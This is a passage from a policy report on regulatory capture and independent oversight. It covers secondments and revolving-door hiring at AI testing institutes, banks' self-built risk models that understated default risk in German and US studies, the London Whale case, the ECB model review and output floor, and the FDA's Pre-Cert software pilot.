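Researchers have studied secondments much less. The closest case they have measured is a German accounting regulator that let its senior officials sit on the boards of public companies while in office. In *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?*, Heese found that companies were less likely to face enforcement after they appointed one of these officials.

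After the appointments, auditors were more likely to express reservations about the companies' accounts, and statistical warning signs of manipulation became more common. Favourable treatment is therefore a more convincing explanation than greater honesty by the companies. But secondments could have a weaker effect, because a secondee normally works full time for the government, while a director has continuing duties to the company.

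Companies can also profit from a secondment without the secondee doing them any favours. In 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the Big Four for lending staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax laws. The committee argued that these staff returned with the inside knowledge to help clients exploit loopholes. KPMG staff had advised on the "patent box", a lower tax rate on profits from patents, and KPMG then marketed its advice on how to use it.

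The committee had a strong case that the firms gained something other taxpayers lacked, but that doesn't show that secondees made the law worse. Showing this would require evidence of what they proposed and what officials would have written without them. Tax officials might have left more loopholes in the law without drafting help from people who knew the clients' tricks.

A similar case in the United States involved people who had formally left their firms. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a 2021 New York Times investigation into former Big Four tax lawyers at the Treasury who drafted rules that benefited their firms' clients, then returned to the same firms with promotions and higher pay. If both sides expect a recruit to return to her firm, she has much the same incentives as a secondee.

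The US Tech Force, a federal programme announced in December 2025, brings technologists into government for limited periods, including staff on leave from technology companies. The risk to their independent judgement depends on whether they keep shares in their employer, whether they have a guaranteed job to return to and, above all, what they work on. An engineer who repairs a benefits website has little opportunity to favour an AI company, but the German study gives reason to worry about an engineer who helps write the tests for her own employer's models.

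### Examiners stationed inside banks

Some bank examiners work in offices inside the bank they supervise. The regulator still employs them, so they have no job at the bank to protect, although some may hope for one. Their experience offers some evidence of how daily contact affects judgement.

In 2009 the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study systemic risk (Beim 2014, testimony to the US Senate). Beim's report described a culture too cautious to respond quickly to new problems. According to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed Secret Recordings and Culture Clash* (2014), a number of people believed that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and had been less forceful as a result.

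Much of the trouble seems to have come from inside the New York Fed. Managers made decisions by consensus and put findings through layers of checks that weakened them. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes a passage about how demoralising it was for examiners when banks complained and senior management did not seem to support them. An examiner without that support might give way to a bank whether she was based there or at the Fed.

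Beim wrote after a disaster, when people are more likely to remember deference as a mistake. The findings that reporters quoted come from interviews and do not compare examiners stationed inside banks with those who visited from outside. They are good evidence of a culture that discouraged challenge, but weaker evidence that stationing examiners in banks caused it.

Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner, worked inside Goldman Sachs between November 2011 and May 2012 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, according to ProPublica's *The Carmen Segarra Tapes*. One dispute was over whether Goldman had a policy on conflicts of interest. ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed* describes a long meeting in which her boss asked, "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" Segarra replied that, professionally, she could not agree. She offered to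 go through her evidence with more senior staff and to accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings.

The New York Fed dismissed Segarra, and she says this was retaliation. The New York Fed says the dismissal was "based entirely on performance grounds" and had nothing to do with concerns she had raised about any institution. It also defended its record as a regulator.

The exchange is direct evidence that a manager pressed an examiner to change a finding, and critics of close contact with industry seldom have such evidence. It doesn't show who was right about Goldman's policy, or whether Segarra's boss was protecting the bank or correcting what looked like a mistake. Segarra had spent months at Goldman without giving way, so working inside a bank does not soften everyone. Her case suggests that an examiner's independence achieves little if her managers can stop a finding before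 anyone else sees it.

### Staff movement in AI oversight

The UK's AI Security Institute has hired several of its leaders from companies whose models it tests. As of June 2026, it listed Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team, as its chief technology officer. Leung was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

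Their careers show that a government can attract people who know how the leading companies work, and so rely less on those companies to interpret test results. Von Knebel warns that borrowed expertise can deepen dependence, but this applies less to people who have left industry permanently than to those who will return to it.

Nobody has shown that these backgrounds have softened the institute's findings. The research on SEC reviewers gives the best reason to think they could, particularly when someone assesses a former employer's model. Researchers could measure those reviewers' mistakes because companies later corrected their accounts, but they have no similar record of dangerous abilities that the institute missed. Shared blind spots may be the more serious problem if the institute's testers learned their methods at the companies they now assess. Hiring from rival companies, universities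 and the intelligence services should reduce that risk.

At the US centre, one person reportedly lost the top job because he had worked in industry. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that while Burns was still going through the hiring process, the department picked Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns had been asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

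Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. If the Post's account is right, the case is evidence that political conflict can determine who leads a testing body. Burns never ran the centre's tests, so the case provides no evidence that he would have favoured Anthropic. Removing a candidate with industry ties also did not give the centre stable leadership, because Fall left after about three months.

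Officials also move from government to AI companies. By September 2026, the Revolving Door Project (2026), an American group that campaigns on the issue, had counted more than 100 former senior staff from the Biden administration at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. This shows the companies want people with government experience. But the count covers staff from across the executive branch, including the White House, many of whom may never have made a decision about AI, and it doesn't show whether anyone acted differently in office because they hoped for such a job.

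Bakul Patel had much more direct influence over rules for industry. As a senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he designed a pilot programme for software used as a medical device, which explored vetting software makers so that their products could face lighter review. In 2022, after more than a decade at the FDA, he joined Google to help build its strategy for digital health and regulation, MedTech Dive reported. Google Research's page *Bakul Patel* calls him the pilot's "architect" and credits him with the FDA's framework for AI-based software.

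A company that makes health software would value this knowledge even if Patel had been a strict regulator, so the move fits the schooling hypothesis as well as the quid pro quo one. The pilot began in 2017, five years before the move, which makes a direct exchange less likely. Yet the federal pay study suggests that many officials protect their chances of an industry job long before they have an offer. The studies of patents and court cases help little here, because they cover thousands of separate decisions rather than the design of a new system, and deHaan and colleagues exclude rulemaking from their conclusions. Records of who proposed the pilot's main features, what alternatives the FDA rejected and when Patel first discussed a job with Google would be better evidence than the move itself.

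## Can supervisors check models that banks build themselves?

Bank supervisors, unlike AI testing institutes, can demand a bank's records, send in examiners and refuse to let the bank use a model they distrust. Yet for nearly two decades they have let large banks use their own statistical models, called internal models, to calculate how much capital they must hold. A bank saves money if its model makes its loans look safe, so bank supervision is a good test of whether experts with legal powers can check a company's technical work when the company benefits from a particular answer.

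### How a bank's model sets its capital

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. Suppose a bank has lent €100m, using €92m of deposits and €8m of shareholders' money. The shareholders bear the first €8m of losses. If borrowers fail to repay more than that, the bank can no longer pay back all its depositors. Governments insure deposits and sometimes rescue banks, so taxpayers may end up covering part of the loss. Banks usually want to hold less capital than regulators would like because they regard shareholders' money as more expensive than borrowed money, though some economists dispute this.

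The first international capital rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, put loans into a few broad classes. An ordinary company loan of €1m required €80,000 of capital, whether the borrower was solid or close to failure. Since riskier borrowers pay more interest, the rule gave banks a reason to prefer lending to them.

Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, tied banks' required capital more closely to risk. A bank with an approved model estimates each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to pay within the next year. In the simpler version of the system, regulators set all the other numbers. Their formula calculates how many similar borrowers would default in the worst year in a thousand, and the bank must hold enough capital to survive such a year.

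Here is the calculation for a €1m loan without collateral, using two different estimates for the same borrower:

| Step | Estimate of 0.38% | Estimate of 0.49% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of such borrowers defaulting in the extremely bad year | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| Loss, if the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Loss beyond what the bank expects in an average year | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Capital, after adjustments for the loan's length (2.5 years) and a 6% safety margin | 5.19% | 5.85% |
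| Capital for the €1m loan | €51,900 | €58,500 |

A difference of about 0.1 percentage points in the estimate therefore changes the capital requirement by €6,600. The effect is larger for the safest borrowers, because the requirement rises most steeply when the estimate is low.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how German supervisors checked banks' models. A bank first had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years. Supervisors then examined the model and could delay approval until they were satisfied. After approval, the bank had to check the model every year and adjust it if its estimates did not match actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and supervisors had to check hundreds of models at once.

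### German loans before and after approval

Behn and colleagues could test the models because supervisors approved them gradually. At any time between 2008 and 2012, the 45 German banks that had chosen the new system had some loans whose capital requirements depended on a model and others whose models were still awaiting approval. The banks estimated default probabilities for both groups, but a low estimate reduced the capital they needed only for the first group.

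| | Capital depended on the model | Still awaiting approval |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks underestimated defaults where this saved them money and slightly overestimated them where it did not. The pattern held every year, through a recession and a recovery, so bad luck in one downturn cannot explain it.

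Because the two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had borrowed from two of the banks at the same time, one with an approved model for that type of loan and one without. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year. Estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not.

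The gap between estimates and defaults was widest for the loans that looked safest, where a low estimate saves the most capital. Sorting the loans into four equal groups by their estimated risk gives this result:

| Estimated risk | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100, from the estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | almost 10 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
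| Second quarter | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| Third quarter | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Highest quarter | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7bn, or 76%. This is a rough figure, and it covers only the part of the loans without collateral.

The interest rates suggest that the banks knew more than they reported. They charged higher rates on loans with low reported risk, even among loans to the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Supervisors did not see the rates on individual loans.

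Some of the gap could have arisen even if every bank was honest. Suppose three banks estimate a company's chance of default at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, and the true figure is 0.5%. The most optimistic bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the official records contain only its estimate of 0.3%. The recorded estimates are therefore too low on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened. But it fits poorly with the interest rates, because a bank that won business through optimism should have been charging less.

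The underestimates were concentrated in new loans. Banks' estimates for existing borrowers did not fall when a model was approved, and supervisors would probably have noticed if they had. But defaults exceeded the estimates by more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made the year before. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. A model's inputs can include judgements, such as how good a company's managers are, and banks had less reason to record bad news once it raised their capital requirements.

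The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. A supervisor who checked whether a model ranked borrowers in the right order could therefore have approved it in good faith, even though its estimates were too low overall.

### Why supervisors missed it

Behn and colleagues consider whether the banks had captured their supervisors or the supervisors were naive, and their results fit both explanations. But even a competent and independent supervisor who looked at one model at a time could have failed for statistical reasons alone.

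Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 0.4% chance of defaulting within a year, and the true figure is 0.6%. The supervisor expects four defaults and sees six. Even a correct model would produce six or more defaults in about one year out of five, so this result is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Across fifty such groups of borrowers, the supervisor would expect 200 defaults and see about 300, which is far too many to be luck. Checking a real model is harder, because defaults cluster in recessions.

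German supervisors had the loan records but no way of seeing the pattern across banks, so they depended on each bank's account of why its own model was sound. The central bank's loan register, which Behn and colleagues used, made it possible to compare banks.

### Different banks, same borrower

In the United States, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the risk estimates that 15 banks gave between 2010 and 2013 for 14,870 large loans, each shared by several banks. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loan in the same quarter, and another's averaged 69% above it.

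Banks with less capital tended to estimate lower chances of default. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate was about 0.07 points lower on average. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from banks with low and high capital could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted size of a typical loan, and so the capital the bank must hold against it, by about a third.

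Plosser and Santos found the same link within individual banks as their capital rose and fell over time. This suggests that the link doesn't arise only because banks that like taking risks both hold little capital and feel optimistic about their borrowers. The link was also stronger for private companies, about which there is less public information to contradict a bank's estimates. Estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks used to set those rates.

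The study does not show which banks' estimates were right, because it compares the estimates with one another rather than with actual defaults. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) also found large differences among nine American banks. Only a few of them set default probabilities systematically higher or lower than the others, so much of the disagreement may have been honest.

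### Banks in 21 countries

If supervisors' capacity matters, banks' models should understate risk most where supervisors are most stretched. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After banks won approval for their models, their average risk weight fell from about 51.5% to 48.6%. This raised the average bank's reported capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points, with no new money from shareholders.

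A fall could have an innocent explanation, since the new system was meant to reward safer lending and measure risk more precisely, and the banks may have moved into safer loans. But better measurement alone would not explain why the fall was larger at banks with little capital, in countries where supervisors had weak legal powers, and where supervisors were overseeing many banks that used models.

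Most worryingly, among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, those with approved models did not report higher risk as trouble approached, and those that also had little capital reported lower risk. Reported risk did rise at the troubled banks without approved models, as it should have.

This is some of the best evidence that a regulator's capacity limits how much a company can distort its own measurements. It is not conclusive, since countries with overstretched supervisors may differ in other ways. When Mariathasan and Merrouche accounted for the kinds of loans each bank held, the sample shrank to 148 yearly observations and the overall fall was no longer statistically significant, though it remained for banks with little capital.

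Europe Economics' *Uses and Abuses of Modelling Adjustments*, a study for a trade association of financial firms, presents the industry's reply. It cites an estimate by the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, that genuine differences in risk explain 75% of the variation in credit risk weights. This is a good reason not to treat every low figure as manipulation. But the estimate concerns differences between banks, so it would not reveal whether most banks were too optimistic at the same time. The German study is a stronger test because it compared estimates with actual defaults.

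A penalty deters misreporting only if the bank expects it to cost more than the misreporting saves. Sizova (2022), in *Banks Next Top Model*, collected data on banks' revisions to their models of market risk and found that the actual penalties for poor models gave banks only weak incentives to improve them and did not deter misreporting.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2bn on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank did not need for lending, made the trades. Other traders called the man behind them the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. A US Senate subcommittee investigated and published a 300-page bipartisan report in March 2013.

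The office had a limit on its "value at risk", an estimate of the most it should lose on all but its worst days. In January 2012 it went over the limit. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, which roughly halved the estimate for the same positions. That put the office back under its limit, and the traders could go on buying.

Part of the fall came from a spreadsheet error, which JPMorgan's own review later found. The spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate moves from 2% to 3%, the change is 40% of the average (1 divided by 2.5) but only 20% of the sum (1 divided by 5), so the market looked about half as volatile as it was. The bank went back to the old model in May.

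*JPMorgan Chase London Whale E* (Zeissler and Metrick, 2014) explains that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised the JPMorgan bank that owned these deposits. JPMorgan told the OCC that its Chief Investment Office had broken its risk limit and that a new model would soon cut the office's estimated risk by 44%. The OCC did not investigate how a new model could cut the estimate almost in half when the portfolio had not changed. The senators criticised the OCC for failing to follow up on this and other warnings.

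The traders also had reasons to want a lower figure. According to the Senate report, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Report Reveals JP Morgan Lying Scheming Rogue Trader Quelle Surprise* (2013), the office's many breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit". Traders and risk staff often attacked the accuracy of the measurements and proposed changes that would lower them. The article itself goes further and calls the new model part of a cover-up. The spreadsheet error suggests at least some carelessness, although people tend to check less carefully for errors that benefit them.

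This is a single case, and investigators chose it because it ended in disaster. Supervisors receive many routine notices, and the important one is easier to spot afterwards. Still, the case shows that a bank can volunteer the crucial fact to a regulator with full legal powers and on-site examiners, and the regulator may still not act on it. The OCC could have asked JPMorgan to run both models side by side and explain the difference, which would have taken some technical skill but mostly a willingness to question good news.

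### Effective challenge

American supervisors had recently told banks how to prevent this. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, came out nine months before JPMorgan changed its model. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Such people need:

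- *incentives*, which are stronger when they did not build the model and when their pay and the company's culture reward criticism;
- *competence*, meaning the technical skill to understand the model and knowledge of the business that uses it;
- *influence*, meaning the authority and support from senior managers to make sure that something changes.

Under the guidance, the challengers are mostly the bank's own staff. They check whether the model's design makes sense, monitor it in use, and compare its forecasts with what later happened (back-testing). The supervisor mainly judges whether the bank does this properly. It can therefore oversee thousands of models without rebuilding each one, but it relies on people the bank pays.

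The Federal Reserve and OCC saw part of this danger, warning that a model's users are less likely to question a result that benefits them, and that its developer "cannot be relied on as an objective or sole source" for judging its quality. JPMorgan had a separate team of model reviewers, but they approved the new value-at-risk model anyway. Separate review was not enough when the traders wanted the model quickly and the reviewers lacked the standing or inclination to stop it.

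On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter, more flexible guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and its three conditions, but makes them easier for a bank to disregard, because supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

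The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30bn in assets. They no longer expect banks to review every model at least once a year, and now say the timing should depend on the model and its use. This could free staff to concentrate on the most important models. It could also make it harder for an examiner to insist that a bank fix a weak model before it causes trouble, because she would have to connect the weakness to an unsafe practice. It is too early to know which effect will be larger.

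The Federal Reserve attributes the changes to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Banks clearly benefit from guidance they can ignore without criticism, but that alone is not evidence of capture.

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are new and changing quickly. For now, banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about them, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*. The most developed rules for checking models in American banking therefore do not cover the kind of AI that the testing institutes examine.

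### Three ways to correct the models

#### Inspecting them

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and began reviewing their internal models in 2017. Behn and colleagues report that the review involved more than 200 on-site examinations and around 100 staff. By the time the ECB published the results in 2021, it had reviewed models at 65 banks and found more than 5,000 shortcomings. Its corrections added about €275bn to the banks' risk-weighted assets, an increase of about 12% for the models it had examined. At the basic capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, that comes to about €22bn of extra capital.

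The review is strong evidence that supervisors with enough staff and legal powers can find faults in a company's models and make the company bear the financial cost. But this takes a lot of work. The ECB needed about four years, even though supervisors had already approved the models once. Some of the increase came from applying the rules more strictly and consistently rather than from catching biased estimates, so the €22bn does not measure how much the banks had benefited from such estimates.

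#### Limiting what they can save

The Basel Committee agreed in 2017 on an "output floor", which limits how much capital a bank can save by using models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard rules that apply to banks without models. If the standard rules give €100bn and a bank's models give €60bn, the bank must use €72.5bn, which raises its basic capital requirement from €4.8bn to €5.8bn.

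An advantage of the floor is that the supervisor doesn't have to understand the models. However good its mathematicians are, a bank can save no more than 27.5%. But the floor does nothing about a bank whose models give €80bn when the correct figure is €95bn. And a bank already at the floor gains no capital relief by moving to borrowers that only its model rates as safer, which brings back the weakness of the 1988 rules. Behn and colleagues noted in 2021 that the reforms faced considerable resistance from bank lobby groups. The EU began to phase in the floor in 2025, and it will reach its full level in 2030, 13 years after the agreement.

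#### Building the supervisor's own

Each year the Federal Reserve runs a stress test to estimate how much large American banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The results help set each bank's capital requirement. The banks supply the data, but the Federal Reserve's staff build the models that estimate the losses, so a bank can't lower its estimated losses by adjusting its own model.

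A bank could lower its capital requirement by studying the Federal Reserve's stress-test model, so how much of the model to disclose has long been disputed. Banks complain that secret models make their requirements unpredictable and keep outsiders from finding mistakes. In December 2024, banking and business groups sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that the law required it to let the public comment on the models and the hypothetical recessions used in the test. In October 2025, its board proposed to publish both in much more detail and to invite comments before using them. Michael Barr, a board member and former head of supervision, voted against the proposal, arguing that it would weaken the test.

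Both sides have a point. A model that determines how billions of dollars are used should be open to criticism, and outside economists could find errors that the Federal Reserve's staff have missed. But if the published model underestimated losses on a certain type of property loan, banks would have a reason to make more of those loans, and the test would become less accurate because they had read the model. If many banks made those loans, they would all be exposed to the same crash. One compromise would be to publish a model's design and past performance while withholding the details that would let a bank calculate its result in advance.

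Behn and colleagues expect that models built by supervisors would reduce the bias, but they doubt that such models would have solved the problem in Germany. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their evidence gives some reason to expect a reduction, because the bias was greatest where the banks had most to gain, and a supervisor does not gain from a low estimate in the same way.

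These approaches have different drawbacks for a regulator worried about dependence. Inspection requires many experts for as long as companies keep changing their models. The floor requires hardly any, but it is crude. A supervisor that builds its own model gets an independent answer, but it still needs the companies' data and has to defend a method that the companies will try to learn.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

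An AI company also measures the risks of its own product and faces consequences that depend on the result. If its safety policy requires expensive safeguards or a delay once a model shows a dangerous ability, the company has a reason to prefer a test that puts the model just below the threshold. The German evidence suggests that results could be biased without anyone falsifying them. The bias could come from many small decisions, such as how long to spend trying to get the model to show an ability or whether to count a partial success.

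The bank studies also suggest looking for this kind of bias where a low risk estimate is worth most and where outsiders have the least information, since it was strongest there. Researchers found it by comparing many cases at once. A tester that sees only one AI company's results for one model would struggle to detect it, like a bank supervisor looking at 1,000 borrowers and six defaults.

Companies default every year, so anyone with the data can eventually discover that a bank's estimates were too low. The comparison with banks fails for the worst AI risks, such as a model helping someone to cause a pandemic, because they have no such record of past failures. Suppose one expert puts the chance of such a disaster at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. Ten years without a disaster would be about 90% likely if the first expert is right and 99.9% likely if the second is. A decade without a disaster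 would therefore hardly help anyone choose between them, even though one estimate is a hundred times the other.

Harms such as fraud, cyberattacks and failures of a model's safeguards happen more often, so they can be counted if somebody collects the reports. An AI regulator could then compare companies' predictions with what actually happened, much as a bank supervisor can.

AI testers have one advantage over bank supervisors, which is that a tester with access to a model can repeat an experiment thousands of times in a few days. Nobody can rerun a borrower's year to see whether the borrower would have defaulted under slightly different conditions. Repeated experiments can produce good evidence of what an AI model can do, but much weaker evidence of how many people will try to misuse it, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. A probability of catastrophe depends on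 all of these.

Bank supervisors who distrust a bank's model can also fall back on the standard rules. These are crude, but they give a figure that doesn't depend on the bank's own risk estimates, and the output floor depends on them. No comparable rule exists for dangerous abilities in AI. The EU decides which models face stricter duties by the amount of computing power used to train them. That amount is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do.

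## Can a regulator approve a company instead of its product?

American bank supervisors mostly judge how well a bank checks its own models, instead of rebuilding every model themselves. Between 2017 and 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explored a bolder version of this idea for medical software in a pilot programme called Pre-Cert, short for precertification. The agency looked at whether a company with a good record of making software could sell new products after a shorter review, or with no review at all.

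The pilot covered software that does a medical job without being part of a physical device, such as a program that checks scans for signs of breast cancer. American law on medical devices dates from 1976, and the FDA's traditional reviews suit hardware better than software. The FDA explained in its design for the scheme, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), that makers of physical devices change their products every few months or years, while software developers do so every few weeks or months. A slow review can therefore delay fixes as well as new features. The FDA also thought that studying the code might not fully reveal whether a product was safe, partly because software often affects patients indirectly, for example through what a doctor does with its output.

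In 2017 the FDA chose nine participants for the pilot: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. Verily had the same parent company as Google, which the pilot's designer, Bakul Patel, joined in 2022. The FDA limited the pilot to nine because of the Paperwork Reduction Act. As the FDA noted in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people or organisations the same questions.

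### How precertification would have worked

The design began with an "excellence appraisal" of the company, which the FDA wrote was "not intended to serve as an audit". A team would spend two to five days with the company's engineers, clinical staff and managers, and judge the company on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and how actively it looked for problems. The company would decide which part of its business to put forward, and which processes and measurements, such as counts of critical bugs or complaints, best showed its quality.

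Companies that passed would get one of two levels of precertification. The higher level required a proven record of delivering and maintaining products, but a company that had never sold a medical device could qualify for the lower one.

The company would then decide whether each new product needed a review, based on how serious the patient's condition was and how much the software's output mattered to the treatment. The FDA would confirm the company's answer. A company at the lower level could sell certain low-risk software without review, and one at the higher level could also sell some moderate-risk software without review. Software that diagnosed or treated critical conditions would need a review regardless of who made it.

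When a review was necessary, the FDA would look mainly at what was specific to the product, such as its clinical results, hazards and the ways someone might attack it. Reviewers would skip documents that mainly showed the company developed software carefully, because the appraisal had already covered this.

Finally, the company would monitor the product in use and share its analyses with the FDA. In the FDA's example, a company notices that radiologists are rejecting more of the findings from its disease-detection software, traces this to a defect and releases a fix. The FDA then sees from the company's next report that the trend has reversed.

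Brad Thompson, a lawyer who represents medical device companies, saw the proposal as a trade. "Industry wants faster approvals. FDA wants more control over industry," he said in Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program*. The FDA would have learned much more about how a company worked than it does from an ordinary application. But it would have seen less of some products, and the company would have chosen much of the evidence.

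### The senators' objections

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA about the pilot in October 2018. RAPS's *Senators Urge FDA to Clarify Intentions for Digital Health Pre-Cert Program* reports that they accepted that digital health needed a new approach, but wanted to know how the FDA would maintain its standards of safety and effectiveness. The FDA replied in June 2019 that precertification was critical to regulating a rapidly changing field. It said it had the legal authority to run the pilot, but acknowledged that it might need Congress's help to introduce the full programme.

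The senators were not satisfied, and in October 2019 they sent another 18 detailed questions, MedTech Dive reported. They doubted that appraising a company could keep the public safe and questioned the pilot's legal basis. They also asked why the companies' performance indicators should be exempt from freedom of information requests. The FDA had said it did not intend to publish individual companies' results, so outside researchers could not have checked them.

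Health Data Management's *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program* describes another objection, that the FDA would receive companies' quarterly analyses of product performance but not the raw data. This could matter even if a company was honest. Suppose an app screens 10,000 people who have a disease and misses it in 3.8% of them. That may look acceptable, but if 9,000 of them are under 65 and the app misses 2% of their cases, it must be missing 20% of the cases among the 1,000 older people. An official with the raw data could find this in minutes, while one with only the average would have to think to ask for a breakdown by age.

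The FDA had some protection against this, because companies would still have been legally required to report injuries and certain malfunctions. It may also have had a practical reason to prefer summaries, since raw data from hundreds of products would be useless without enough analysts to study it. But it could have asked for the right to inspect the data when a summary looked odd, without collecting all of it.

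Thompson thought the FDA's 2019 reply avoided some of the senators' questions. They had asked why companies with little or no medical device experience could take part. He told MedTech Dive that the FDA had answered by describing how open-minded it was, "but that's not what the senators asked." The senators' concerns did not come only from hostility to business. Thompson shared many of them, and AdvaMed, an industry group, had also told the FDA that it needed to settle the question of legal authority.

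### What the tests found

The FDA did not let companies use the shortcut during testing. Its test plan, also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019), described two kinds of test.

In the retrospective tests, staff took complete applications that the FDA had already reviewed and extracted only the parts that a shortened review would include. They listed what else they would need to judge the product, then checked whether an appraisal of the company would have supplied it. This was partly guesswork, because no appraisal had taken place.

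The prospective tests used new products from companies that volunteered. The FDA appraised each company, which also submitted a full application in the normal way. Some staff assembled a mock package for a shortened review, and a separate team tried to judge the product from that alone. If the team found a gap, it could ask to see specific parts of the full application. The FDA based its official decision on the full application, so a mistake in the mock review could not put an unsafe product on the market.

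This was a careful design, but the plan set a weak standard for success. The FDA would consider its approach confirmed once the framework stopped changing from one application to the next. That could happen because the framework worked or because reviewers had run out of ideas to improve it. The number of products mattered too. If a shortened review would miss a serious problem in one product out of 20, a test on ten products would have about a 60% chance of finding no misses.

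The pilot had few products to test. The FDA had limited formal use of the new approach to new types of device, which go through a process called De Novo classification. A De Novo decision sets conditions for later devices that are substantially the same, including those from companies outside the pilot, so the FDA could not try out special conditions on participating companies alone. Its final report gives no figure for how often the shortened and full reviews reached the same conclusion.

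In the retrospective tests, reviewers needed either a brief statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without further checks, or a detailed account of the appraisal that they could examine themselves. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers with no first-hand experience of the appraisals. Informal dialogue in general has the same problem. An official who has spent three days with a company's engineers may understand the company well, but a colleague who has to make the decision must either trust her verdict or go through much of the evidence again.

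FDA staff began the appraisals without fixed criteria because they did not want to settle on a method too early. That was a sensible way to explore, but it made the results "less specific than would be necessary" for regulatory decisions. The FDA also could not require participants to provide more information than the law already required. Participants volunteered a lot of information, but they worked in different ways, and staff struggled to turn it into a method that others could repeat.

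FDA staff learned from the companies how they used automated testing and how their products could report malfunctions in real time. They also collected 250 indicators from company visits, appraisals, a public workshop, public comments and published research, and sorted the common ones into nine categories, such as complaints, defects and security. This supports the argument that dialogue makes regulators more competent. But a list of what companies measure does not show which measurements predict safe products. To find that out, the FDA would have needed to compare companies' scores with how their products later performed.

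The FDA's most important conclusion was that appraising a company could not replace product-by-product reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It thought such reviews were particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel devices. It was not even ready to say which low-risk devices could safely rely on an appraisal alone. The 2019 design would have let some companies sell certain moderate-risk products without review, so the senators' doubts about safety were reasonable.

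The idea partly succeeded, because the FDA found that information about how a company develops software could apply to several of its products. A company with ten products might need to prove only once that it tests its updates properly. Reviewers could then spend more time checking whether each product works.

### How dependent the FDA became

The pilot itself made the FDA much less dependent on companies than the full programme might have done:

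| Kind of dependence | During the pilot | Under the proposed programme |
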